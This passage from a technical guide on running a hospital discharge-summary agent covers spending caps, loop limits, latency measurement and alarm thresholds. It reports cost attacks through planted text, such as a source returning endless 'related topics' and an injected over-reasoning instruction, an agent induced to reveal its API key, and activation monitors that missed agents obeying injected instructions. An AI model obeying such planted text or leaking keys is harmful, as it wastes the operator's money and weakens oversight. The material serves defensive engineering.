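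It makes sense to set the cap in money rather than tokens because, as Syphard points out, a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it has to repeat a task to get it right. All runs for the same decision should also share one budget, because otherwise each repeated run would get another dollar to spend. This matters even more when several layers of software each retry a failed call, as discussed in the section on circuit breakers.

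### Parallel calls and late bills

Some agents split a task among sub-agents that run at the same time. Suppose $0.30 is left in a run's budget and eight sub-agents each need to reserve $0.10 for a call. If they all read the balance before any reserves money, all eight calls appear affordable and the run could spend $0.80. To prevent this, the gateway has to check the balance and reserve the money in one operation that no other call can interrupt. Three calls then go ahead, and five have to wait or stop.

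The hospital could instead give each sub-agent its own share of the budget. This is simpler, but one sub-agent may run out while another has money it doesn't need.

When a call times out, the gateway may stop waiting for a reply while the provider continues to process the request and charges for it. If the gateway returns the reserve to the budget immediately, the run can spend that money twice. The gateway should hold the reserve until the actual cost is available, or count the full amount as spent.

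The provider's billing data can arrive hours after the calls, so the gateway needs its own ledger to enforce a cap. It updates the ledger after every reply. The hospital should still compare the ledger with the provider's bill each day. If the bill is higher, the price list may be out of date, or some calls may not have passed through the gateway.

### An accounting agent that spent $50,000

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The case comes from the September edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy.

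*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail on the same case. The agent was meant to resolve anomalies in the ledger of an unnamed financial company. It came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem.

The figures work out to about $3.33 per call, at more than four calls a second. At $3 per million tokens, $3.33 would pay for over a million tokens of fresh input. A model is unlikely to process that much text in a quarter of a second. Probably either the agent was making many calls in parallel or the bill included charges for services other than the model, but outsiders can't tell which without a breakdown of the bill.

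Churchill argues that a dashboard or spending alert would have come too late, and that the limit has to apply before each paid call. At $50,000 an hour, a 15-minute delay costs $12,500, while a $100 cap on the task would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds at the average rate.

A cap might not have protected the company's transactions, because the agent could write directly to its billing databases. Bilal and colleagues propose setting an agent's execution budget, permitted tools and required checks together, based on how much the agent may do on its own. The discharge agent's quota of two bookings per run is one such budget. It protects the hospital's calendar better than the $1 cap does, because a booking costs so little that the agent could make many before reaching the cap.

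### Limits on steps, tools, time and repeats

A spending cap may be slow to stop a loop of cheap calls, so the hospital also needs limits on quantities other than money. Each of these limits misses some kinds of runaway behavior.

| Limit for the discharge agent | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 model calls per run | A loop that keeps calling the model | A few calls with very long inputs, or sub-agents that each have their own count |
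| 5 calls to any one tool | Repeated searches with the same tool | A loop that moves between many tools |
| 10 minutes per run | A slow loop, or a tool that never replies | A fast loop with many parallel calls |
| 2 identical calls per run | Exact repetition | Repetition with small changes to the arguments |
| 4,000 output tokens per call | Reasoning that does not end | Many short calls |

The right limits depend on the task. DAYJOB allows 1,000 turns, six hours and 600 seconds per model call because its tasks would take a professional a day or more. A discharge agent that normally makes eleven model calls could waste a great deal before reaching these limits. The time limit in the table is only meant to stop runaway spending, and the next section covers how long a clinician should have to wait.

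Loop detection is the hardest of these limits to get right. CNCF recommends blocking identical consecutive calls. The gateway can do this by putting each call's arguments into a standard order, then comparing the tool's name and arguments with those of the previous call. But this check misses an agent that alternates between the laboratory and medication tools, because it never makes the same call twice in a row. Counting identical calls over the whole run catches this pattern.

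Small changes defeat that rule too. The agent might ask for blood results from the last 24 hours, then the last 25, then the last 26. To catch this, the software can compare what the tools return. If four calls in a row add no new information to the history, the run has probably stopped making progress.

Some repetition is legitimate, such as when an agent checks whether a pending blood result has arrived. Having ordinary software wait for the result and then restart the agent would be cheaper, because each check by the agent resends the whole history.

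Limits on individual runs also don't protect against a fault that starts too many runs. If a software error triggered 10,000 runs of the same summary at 16 cents each, the hospital would spend $1,600 even if every run stayed within its limits. The hospital therefore also needs a daily cap for the whole service, perhaps $500 if a normal day costs $250.

### Attacks that run up the bill

Some attackers try to run up an organisation's costs or spend its money for their own benefit. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software security risks, calls the weakness they exploit "unbounded consumption". It moved this risk from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. In OWASP's example, the first turn of a session costs about $0.001 and the hundredth costs about $0.50. No single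 request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but the hundred turns cost about $25 in total if the cost rises evenly.

An attacker can start such a session by planting text in something the agent reads. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent whose source kept returning more "related topics" to look up. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02.

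The simulation demonstrates the mechanism, but its figures are weak evidence about real losses, because Forcepoint chose both the maximum of 500 calls and the price of $0.02 per call and has not seen this attack in the real world. The comparison also leaves out legitimate work, so a limit that made the agent useless by stopping every run after one call would have done just as well in this test.

Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh also describes an attack that adds an instruction to an ordinary question, telling the model to examine its own reasoning from every angle. The question looks short and harmless, but the model can use far more output tokens than it needs. The limit on output per call caps how many tokens the attack can use in each call.

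The largest reported losses come from stolen keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes cases that researchers at Google and Mandiant investigated. In one, an attacker supplied stolen keys to a service that resells access to AI models, made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and left the victim with almost $1 million in charges.

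Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an exposed agent dashboard at METR, an AI research organisation, and got the agent to reveal its key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and spent credits that METR valued at about $600,000.

A cap on each summary doesn't protect against this kind of theft, because the attacker sends calls directly to the provider. The hospital should set a spending limit on the key itself if the provider offers one. It should also store the key in the gateway, where the agent can't access or reveal it. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team. These would also make it easier to trace a sudden rise in spending.

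An alarm based only on total spending can miss the start of an attack. One group of attackers tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. If the provider offers a log of individual calls, the hospital can compare it with the gateway's ledger. Any call that appears only in the provider's log deserves immediate investigation, even if it cost a fraction of a cent.

### Alarms for cost

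The hospital needs a warning before a run reaches its cap, a stop at the cap, and an alarm for slow changes across many runs.

The warning could come at half the cap, or $0.50, about three times what the agent's model calls normally cost. The stuck run described above passes this point on its 30th call and has 10 calls left before it stops. At the pace of the agent that sorted home readings, those 10 calls take about a minute and a half, too little time for an engineer to open the trace and decide what to do. The warning should therefore trigger an automatic response, such as telling the agent to finish with the information it has and marking the trace for review.

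When a run reaches its cap, the gateway refuses further model calls and the clinician receives a message that the draft is incomplete. Ordinary software should write this message, because the agent can no longer call the model. One stopped run does not justify waking an engineer, but several in an hour might. A breach of the daily cap or an unexplained call on the key should alert someone at once, and that person needs the authority to disable the key. Singh warns that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and that finance teams rarely review how agents work, so an alarm that reaches only one of them may achieve little.

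CNCF also recommends an alert when one session costs more than a set multiple of the agent's rolling average. This can catch a run that used the wrong model or accumulated too much text but stayed below the cap. It is less useful against gradual growth, because the average rises along with the costs. A summary whose cost rises by 2% a week will cost almost three times as much after a year, even though no run costs much more than the ones just before it.

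The trend alarm should therefore use a fixed baseline, such as the month after the last approved release. It should measure cost per accepted decision, which is all spending, including failed runs and rejected drafts, divided by the number of drafts that clinicians sign. Suppose the hospital spends $250 on 1,000 drafts and clinicians sign 950 of them, so each accepted draft costs about 26 cents. The hospital then switches to a cheaper model and spends $200 on the next 1,000 drafts, but clinicians sign only 700. The cost per draft falls by 20%, but the cost per accepted draft rises to about 29 cents, and staff have to write 250 more summaries by hand.

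This measure looks better when clinicians sign without reading, so the hospital should consider it alongside the rate of unsupported claims.

When the alarm goes off, the team can break the cost down into prices, number of calls, tokens per call and cached share. For example, a fall in the cached share after a release suggests that the prompt changed. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also advises alerting on sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate planted instructions or an attempt to overload the service.

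### When a hard case reaches the cap

Hard caps stop difficult cases as well as faulty ones, which is the main objection to them. A patient with a long and complicated stay has more notes to read, so the agent needs more calls, just as the agent that sorted home readings needed more for emergencies. If the cap is too low, the patients whose summaries need the most care will be left without a draft.

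Published averages can hide this effect. Finley and colleagues exclude attempts that end in a time-out or another error from DAYJOB's scores, so the scores don't show how often the limits cut off hard tasks. A hospital that calculates its average cost only from completed summaries would also miss the ones its limits cut off.

A loose cap can still be useful. A cap of $1 per summary is about six times the normal cost of the agent's model calls, but even if all 1,000 summaries reached it, those calls would cost no more than $1,000. That is a tolerable loss compared with $50,000 in an hour. The hospital can also set a higher cap for long stays. Ordinary software should choose the cap before the run starts, based on the length of the patient's record, because an agent stuck in a loop could keep asking for a higher one.

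A cap can also pause a run instead of ending it. The software saves the history, and a person decides whether to grant another dollar. IT Brew describes a similar arrangement at the software company Domino Data Lab, where each employee has a token budget and a way to approve more. This works for agents only if requests are rare. With ten requests a day, someone could look at each trace, but a hundred would probably lead to the hurried approvals described in the previous section.

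The hospital can measure whether the cap does more harm than good. It can give a second dollar to each of a sample of runs that reached the cap and count how many produce a draft that a clinician accepts. If 15 out of 20 do, the cap is too low for those patients. If only one does, the hospital has spent up to $20 to get one more accepted draft, and it would be better to hand such cases to a clinician early, with the partial draft and a list of the records the agent has already read.

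## Measuring latency and acting on it

A run can stay under its spending cap and still finish too late to be useful. Measured latency depends on when the clock starts, when it stops and whether the hospital counts runs that never produced a draft.

### Where the time goes

The clinician's wait begins with the request for a draft and ends when the draft appears on the screen with the checker's verdicts. In the hospital example, this typically takes about 48 seconds:

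| Part of the wait | Typical draft | What can make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing before the run starts | 1 second | Many requests at once |
| Time to the first token of each model reply | 3.3 seconds (11 calls at 0.3 seconds) | A busy provider |
| Generation of the rest of each reply | 31.5 seconds (4,500 tokens at 7 milliseconds) | Long reasoning or a slower model |
| Tool time | 4 seconds (10 calls at 0.4 seconds) | A slow database |
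| Checks | 8 seconds, almost all for the claim checker | One slow call to the judge |
| Retries | None | Errors and timeouts |
| Human approval | None | A tool call that the policy check sends to a person |

Generation accounts for about two-thirds of the wait, so latency depends heavily on the length of the model's replies. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median wait for a model reply was about 2.7 seconds, and 90% of waits lasted between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra output token added about 19 milliseconds, while input length made no measurable difference between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. At that speed, the discharge agent's 4,500 output tokens would take 87 seconds. To deliver a draft within a minute, the hospital needs a faster model or shorter replies.

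The same model can also slow down when its server is busy. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured 7 milliseconds per token when a server handled one request at a time and 30 milliseconds when it handled four. At the slower rate, the hospital's 31.5 seconds of generation would become 135 seconds, even if the agent and its text stayed the same.

The share of time spent on tools varies too much between agents for the hospital to rely on a published figure. *SPORK* (2026) reports 16% to 37% across three workloads, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13% to 48%. Some agents also take time to start. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting a coding agent and its container (the isolated environment it runs in) took 31% to 48% of each task's time.

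Waiting for human approval can take longer than the rest of an agent's run. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from a large agent platform. When an agent asked its user a question, the median pause before the next model request was 47 seconds, and 1% of pauses lasted more than 25 minutes. With pauses like these, a discharge run that needed one approval would usually miss a one-minute target.

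### Which clock matters to whom

The time to the first token matters in a chat because the user starts reading then, but nobody reads an agent's half-finished tool call. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that in long agent sessions, generation time can exceed the time to the first token by a factor of hundreds or more. The discharge agent's ratio is only about ten to one, but its clinicians still see nothing until the draft is ready. A provider's figures for first-token time and speed per token also leave out the time taken by the hospital's own tools.

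To measure how long a clinician waits, the timer has to start when the clinician makes the request. Suppose 40 clinicians request drafts at once after the morning ward rounds, and the hospital can process eight at a time. If each batch takes 48 seconds, the last eight drafts arrive four minutes after they were requested. A timer that starts with each run would show 48 seconds for all 40.

The patient waits until someone signs the draft, which may be long after the agent finishes it. Chang and colleagues found that the median session of a deployed coding agent was active for 20% of its lifetime, with pauses to wait for approvals, follow-up instructions and other agents. If clinicians usually open a draft ten minutes after requesting it, cutting the drafting time from 48 seconds to 30 helps nobody. The hospital would do better to use the spare time for a more thorough check.

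Engineers need a separate time for each part, and a badly placed timer can hide one of them. Sreenivasa found that a timer around the model call also counted the time the agent's software spent preparing the request and reading the reply. That work took only milliseconds, but the same kind of mistake can hide longer delays. *DynAMO* (2026) first reported a tool time of zero because the tools had not been timed. With timers and realistic delays added, tools accounted for 9% of the total. The hospital can look for untimed work by comparing each run's total time with the time its spans cover, counting overlapping spans only once.

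### Why averages and added percentiles mislead

Few clinical studies report latency, according to Liu, Brown and colleagues' *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (2026). Their system uses two model calls to predict which emergency patients will return and need admission. With commercial models, it took a mean of 1.2 to 2.1 seconds per patient, but the mean doesn't show how long the slowest predictions took.

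Even a mean and a p95 together can hide very slow cases. Chang and colleagues timed 3,170 occasions when a coding agent's software had a model summarise a long history. The mean was 156 seconds and the p95 was 161, but the 99th percentile was 775 seconds, almost 13 minutes. At the hospital, the slowest 1% would be ten drafts a day.

Delays also accumulate over a run. If each of 10 steps is independently slow 5% of the time, about 40% of runs contain at least one slow step (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice, slow steps often occur together, for example because several tools use the same overloaded database. Fewer runs are then affected, but each of them is delayed much more.

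For the same reason, the hospital can't add the p95s of the steps to get the p95 of the run. Suppose each of ten steps normally takes 2 seconds but independently takes 10 seconds in 10% of cases. Each step's p95 is 10 seconds, so the sum is 100 seconds. The run's actual p95 is 44 seconds, because few runs have more than three slow steps. If the steps are slow in only 4% of cases, each p95 falls to 2 seconds and the sum to 20, but the run's p95 is 36 seconds. The sum can therefore be far too high or far too low. The hospital should measure each run from start to finish and take the percentile of those totals.

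Running calls in parallel saves time, but the claim checker still waits for the slowest of its 40 judge calls. If each call is independently slow 5% of the time, 87% of drafts will wait for at least one slow call. Reducing that to 5% of drafts would require each call to be slow only about 0.13% of the time.

### Runs that never finish

Leaving out failed runs makes an agent look faster than it is. Suppose clinicians request 1,000 drafts and 940 arrive, 920 of them within 60 seconds. The other 60 runs time out, fail or continue until the clinician gives up. The agent meets a 60-second target for 98% of completed drafts but only 92% of all requests.

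This mistake also makes unhelpful changes look like improvements. If the hospital shortened its time limit from ten minutes to one, the score would rise to 100% because every completed draft would meet the target, but no clinician would receive a draft any sooner. Including the durations of runs that fail immediately causes a similar problem, because an error after 0.1 seconds lowers the median.

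The hospital should therefore record each request when it arrives and later mark it as completed, failed, timed out or abandoned. A run that stopped at ten minutes without producing a draft counts as taking at least ten minutes. If more than 5% of requests end without a draft, the p95 time to a finished draft is undefined, and the dashboard should show "undefined" instead of a number.

If a run times out after ten minutes and the second attempt takes 48 seconds, the clinician has waited almost 11 minutes. A dashboard that treats the two attempts as unrelated runs would show one failure and one normal draft. The decision identifier in the trace links the two attempts.

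### Hyperscribe's speed and reliability

Hyperscribe, an agent from the medical-records company Canvas Medical, turns conversations between clinicians and patients into chart updates, such as a new diagnosis or a prescription order. It processes the audio in segments during the visit. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports a median processing time of 8.1 seconds per segment. The slowest stage, which identifies the clinician's instructions in the transcript, took a median of 5.9 seconds, but for one segment in twenty it took 16.3 seconds (the p95) or longer, about twice the median for all stages combined.

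The 8.1 seconds apparently covers only the time from detecting an instruction to finishing the chart command. Transcribing the audio and identifying the speakers come earlier, with medians of 1.1 and 1.6 seconds, so the clinician probably waits longer than 8.1 seconds. To keep delays predictable, Canvas uses models that do not reason at length before answering, even though reasoning models might produce better notes.

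Unlike the stage times, which come from logs of live use, the reliability figures come from experiments. Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 stored or synthetic cases and generated about 57,000 notes. At least one error occurred in 6.6% of attempts, mostly because a model returned output in the wrong format. Retries resolved 94.2% of these errors, which raised the completion rate to 99.6% and left about 220 failed notes.

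These experiments can't show how often the live service fails, for example when many clinics use it at once. The completion rate also counts a note that needed several attempts the same as one that succeeded immediately, although the clinician would have waited longer for it. Canvas Medical, the developer, funded the work, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors, so the conclusion that the speed is clinically acceptable is the developer's own judgement.

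### The time that monitoring adds

A check that uses a language model can take longer than the action it checks. In October 2026, *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram) timed a monitor that reads an agent's history and reasoning before each action. A monitor call took 33 seconds, compared with 5.8, 8.8 and 30 seconds for a turn by each of three agents. One in ten monitor calls took more than 55 seconds. The monitor also needed 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. The times are only a rough guide because they come from 24 calls on one type of processor.

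Running this monitor before all ten tool calls would add five and a half minutes to the hospital's 48-second draft. Even running it only once, before booking an appointment, would raise the total to 81 seconds.

The monitor was slow mainly because it generated so many tokens, an average of 1,823 per call. It took 18 milliseconds per token, which is close to the speed Sreenivasa measured for ordinary agents. A check that answers in a few words is much faster. In the coding sessions that Chang and colleagues studied, extra model calls for tasks such as safety checks and loop detection produced only about 19 tokens each, which takes 0.4 seconds at Sreenivasa's rate.

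However, short answers can be less accurate. Anthropic's two-stage classifier limits the delay by writing out its reasoning only for the few calls that its quick first stage blocks.

The hospital can also choose when each check runs:

- **Before the action.** The agent waits for the full check. The hospital needs this for any call that changes a record or sends data outside.
- **Alongside the action.** The tool call and the check start together, and the software withholds the result from the agent until the verdict arrives. If the call takes 0.4 seconds and the check takes 0.5, the agent waits 0.5 seconds instead of 0.9. This is suitable only for reading data inside the hospital, because a denied call will already have run.
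- **After the action.** The agent doesn't wait, and the check can process many calls at once, which makes it cheaper.

Fayyazi and colleagues found that a monitor used 3.2 seconds of processor time per call when it handled 24 calls at once. At that rate, one processor could review all 10,000 of the hospital's daily tool calls in about nine hours, compared with 92 hours if it handled them one at a time. A monitor that is too slow to run before each call could therefore still review the day's calls overnight, but some patients will have left before it finds a problem.

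The claim checker can also start before the agent finishes writing. The hospital's model takes about ten seconds to write a draft, so the checker could start on the medication section while the model writes the rest. This would shorten the clinician's wait for the eight-second check without weakening it, as long as the checker rechecks any section that the agent later changes.

### What slow and fast runs suggest

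A slow run often has a cause that also affects cost or accuracy, and its trace can help narrow down that cause. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that latency rose with the number of times an agent went through its loop. If a slow run made many more model calls than usual, the agent may be stuck repeating the same steps, or the patient may have a complicated history. Comparing the run with others for similar patients helps to tell which is more likely.

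If the number of calls is normal, a single long wait may explain the delay. Zheng and colleagues found that in 12% of the tasks they studied with sequential model requests, one gap between requests took up more than half of the total time. At the hospital, such a gap could come from a failing database or a pending approval. The slow component may also be outside the hospital's control. In the web-search tasks in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, waiting for web services took 49% of the time on average and local tool work took 10.5%, so a faster local server would have made little difference.

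When every model call is slow, the team should look at the token counts. Longer replies suggest a change in the prompt or the model, or planted instructions that make the model reason at length. If the replies are no longer than usual, the provider is probably overloaded.

An unusually fast run may also be faulty. At the hospital's normal speed, a run with ten tool calls and a draft takes about 39 seconds. If the agent finishes a draft in 12 seconds, it may have skipped fetching the patient's records, like the agents in Gurram's study that answered without a tool call. If drafts suddenly reach clinicians eight seconds sooner, the claim checker may have stopped running. These are inferences from how the agent works, and none of these studies tested whether short run times reveal skipped steps. Because a short hospital stay or a faster model could also explain a fast run, it is better to check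 the trace for the required tool calls and verdicts than to stop the agent automatically.

### Alarms for latency

The shortest limit is a step timeout, which ends a single call that takes too long. Each tool needs its own timeout. Five seconds may be more than enough for the medication database, but in one web-browsing workload in *SPORK*, tool calls had a median of 1.19 seconds and a p95 of 70 seconds. A five-second timeout there would cut off at least one call in twenty. For a model call, the timeout should allow for the longest permitted reply. At 7 milliseconds per token, 4,000 tokens take 28 seconds, so the hospital might set the timeout to 40 seconds.

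When a step times out, the software should check whether the call took effect before it tries again or tells the agent that the tool is unavailable. A booking system, for example, may have made the appointment and then failed to reply. A single timeout does not need an engineer's attention, but an increase in timeouts for one tool should trigger an alert to the team that runs it.

Even with a timeout on each step, many moderately slow steps can add up to a long wait for the clinician. Eleven model calls of just under 40 seconds each and ten tool calls of just under five seconds each would take about eight minutes without triggering a timeout. The hospital therefore also needs a deadline for the whole decision, such as two minutes from the clinician's first request, including queueing, checks and repeated runs.

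At the deadline, ordinary software should tell the clinician that the draft is late and let them either wait or write the summary by hand. The run can continue until the ten-minute limit stops it, so the clinician may still get a draft for a patient with a long history. The system should never skip a check because of the deadline. If only the claim checker is late, the clinician can start reading the draft, clearly marked as unchecked, but the signature button should stay disabled.

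A service-level objective is a stated target for the service over time, and it shows whether delays have become a general problem. The hospital could set a target of having 95% of requested drafts complete and checked within 60 seconds, measured over 30 days. This target covers all requested drafts, so failed runs are included in the figure. The team also can't meet it by switching the checker off, since only checked drafts count as complete.

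The hospital also needs written rules for unclear cases. A request that the clinician cancels within five seconds was probably a mistake and can be left out, but a later cancellation should count as a miss because the clinician may have given up. A draft that waits for human approval should count as late, since the clinician is still waiting. The team can separately track the time excluding approvals to see whether the agent itself has become slower.

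With this target, 50 drafts a day can be late by any amount. A second target, such as 99% within three minutes, would limit long delays. The late drafts a target allows are its error budget, and when the team needs an alert depends on how quickly the agent uses it up.

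## Setting thresholds and deciding who is alerted

An alarm threshold is the value at which software alerts someone to a possible fault. A lower threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms, so the hospital has to decide how many missed faults and false alarms it can accept. That decision depends on the signal. The claim checker judges 40,000 claims a day, whereas the policy check may deny calls in only ten runs.

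### Claim flags when most claims are sound

Suppose 2% of the day's claims are unsupported, twice the share in the earlier example. With the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, the checker flags 720 of the 800 unsupported claims and 1,960 of the 39,200 supported ones. Only 27% of its 2,680 flags are correct, and if flags are independent, about 94% of drafts contain at least one.

The general formula is:

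precision = (recall × unsupported share) ÷ (recall × unsupported share + false-positive rate × sound share)

Because almost all claims are sound, the false-positive rate matters most. At 90% recall, that rate would have to fall to 1.8% for half of the flags to be correct, and to 0.2% for nine in ten to be correct.

With these figures, clinicians see an average of 2.7 flags per draft, about two of them false. If checking a claim against its source takes 30 seconds, the clinicians who sign drafts spend a combined 22 hours a day on flags. That is less than two minutes for each error found, which is little time to spend catching a wrong dose but a lot for a mistaken remark about appetite. Clinicians are also more likely to dismiss flags unread when nearly every draft has one.

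A flag is worth showing if the chance it is correct, multiplied by the harm a correction would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking it. The hospital should therefore set a low threshold for doses and allergies and a higher one for less important claims. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%. If the hospital applied it to every claim, flags would fall from 2,680 to 952 a day and precision would rise to 59%, but the checker would miss 240 unsupported claims instead of 80. If a judge returns only a verdict, with no score to adjust, the hospital can run it three times and choose how many rejections are needed to flag a claim.

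The daily number of flags can also reveal a change in the agent, but it is not very sensitive. When the unsupported share doubles from 1% to 2%, flags rise by only 15%, from 2,340 to 2,680. A rise in the checker's false-positive rate from 5% to 5.9% would have the same effect without any change in the drafts. Reading 100 randomly chosen flags helps to tell which has happened. About 27 would be correct if the agent had become worse, compared with about 13 if the checker had.

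### Counting false alarms per draft

A false-positive rate per claim can seem acceptable even when most drafts with no unsupported claims are wrongly flagged. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that organisations should count false alarms per task, because staff review whole tasks rather than individual checks. If a task has ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, 40.1% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. For drafts with 40 claims, each checked once under the same assumptions, the share is 87%.

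These figures assume that false alarms occur independently. The share of harmless ten-check tasks with a false alarm could range from 5%, if false alarms always occurred together, to 50%, if they never did. The hospital therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate per draft directly. It can take drafts that clinicians have confirmed as sound, record the highest suspicion score of any claim in each draft, and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed.

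Gao calculates that this takes at least 59 independent harmless cases if the hospital wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of sound drafts will raise an alarm. With exactly 59, the threshold must be the highest score among them. That score may be so high that the checker misses most real faults, so a larger sample is better.

Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In one test, a monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's result, with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant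 to give 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20% on new cases.

The test used one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had required in advance. Each case also combined ten attempts at the same task, so the rates don't apply to a single run. The result still shows why the hospital should compare claim checkers at the threshold it plans to use instead of choosing the one with the best overall ranking score.

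Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, and even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29. The software therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. A dashboard could easily show this as a false-alarm rate of zero, so it needs a separate status for monitors without a valid threshold.

### Rare counts

A single attempt at a high-harm action already triggers an alert. To set a threshold for other disallowed attempts, the team needs to know how much the daily count varies by chance. Suppose an average of 10 runs a day contain at least one such attempt. If these runs are independent and the average is steady, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible daily total.

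| Alarm when the daily count reaches | False alarms while the average is still 10 | Chance of an alarm on a day when the average has doubled to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Once in 12 days | 90% |
| 20 | Once in 290 days | 53% |
| 25 | Once in 58 years | 16% |

A threshold of 20 is reasonable for an alarm that someone investigates the next day, but it misses smaller changes. If the daily average rises from 10 to 15, the chance of an alarm on any given day is only 12%. A weekly count detects these changes better because the expected total rises from 70 to 105, while chance variation is only about 8 in either direction.

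Monitoring more counts produces more false alarms. If the hospital sets a similar threshold for each of 12 tools, and each count raises a false alarm once every 290 days, the team will receive one about every 24 days.

Clustering distorts the calculation more. Suppose the same average of 10 runs a day comes from an average of two problems, such as a template that needs a missing permission, and each problem affects five runs. Twenty affected runs then require only four problems in one day. If the number of problems per day follows a Poisson distribution, four or more occur on 14% of days, or about once a week instead of once in 290 days.

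The team can detect clustering by comparing the variance of the daily counts with their mean, which are equal in a Poisson distribution. In this example, the variance is 50 and the mean is 10. The best remedy is to group runs with the same cause and count the causes instead of the runs. Otherwise, the team can set the threshold from the hospital's own history. Sixty ordinary days are enough to find a count that the hospital exceeds about once a month, but not to confirm one that it should exceed once a year.

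### What a count of zero permits

Suppose a new version of the agent completes 1,000 runs without a disallowed attempt. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, which could still mean up to three runs with a disallowed attempt each day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean runs, which would take about a month.

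Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating how common a side effect could be when it never appeared in a trial. Gao's minimum of 59 cases comes from the same arithmetic, because 3 ÷ 59 is about 5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because a study found no adverse events. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The hospital can ask similar questions about its agent. If its check catches only 83% of harmful calls, as Anthropic's classifier did in one test, the bound after 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.3% to about 0.36%. If all the runs came from one ward with simple cases, the bound does not apply to the rest of the hospital.

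### Late drafts and the error budget

The hospital's latency target allows 5% of requested drafts to take longer than 60 seconds. With 30,000 requests in 30 days, the error budget is 1,500 late drafts. An alert whenever more than 5% of drafts are late over a short period would be useless. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on reliability engineering, calculates that such a rule with a ten-minute window could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. (SLO stands for service-level objective.)

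Requiring the problem to last for an hour without interruption doesn't solve this. A service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger the alert, because each recovery would restart the hour.

Google recommends alerting on the burn rate, which measures how fast a service uses its budget:

burn rate = share of late drafts ÷ permitted share of late drafts

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 2, it lasts 15. To set a threshold, the team decides how much of the budget a problem may use before someone hears about it:

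burn-rate threshold = share of the budget used × length of the target period ÷ length of the alert window

Using 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour gives 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. Google suggests this as a starting point for a page, an urgent message to the engineer on call. For slower problems, it suggests a ticket, which someone handles on the next working day. The table applies Google's starting points to the hospital and assumes that requests arrive evenly, at about 42 an hour.

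| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Late share that triggers the alert | Late drafts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 72% | 30 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 30% | 75 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 5% | 150 | Ticket |

The 72% is much higher than in Google's main example, where the target is 99.9% and the same burn rate corresponds to only 1.44% of requests. yair_stark (2022), in *error budget is all you need part 1*, defends the 72% by arguing that a 95% target already allows 2,160 minutes of complete failure a month. He also calculates that below a target of about 93%, the one-hour alert can never fire, because even a complete failure uses less than 2% of the budget in an hour.

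The defence is logically sound, but the hospital may still want to know sooner. If drafting stopped completely, the one-hour alert would take about 44 minutes to fire. The target of 99% within three minutes permits 300 very late drafts in 30 days, so six in one hour use 2% of the budget. An alert at that threshold would fire about 12 minutes after a complete stop, including the three minutes before the first draft counts as very late.

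Percentage thresholds also work badly when demand varies. At night, three late drafts out of three would trigger a page after using 0.2% of the budget. After the morning ward rounds, 120 late drafts out of 200 would use 8% of the budget without triggering the one-hour alert, because only 60% were late. yair_stark therefore recommends alerting on the number of late requests. The hospital would page an engineer after 30 late drafts in an hour, regardless of the total number of drafts.

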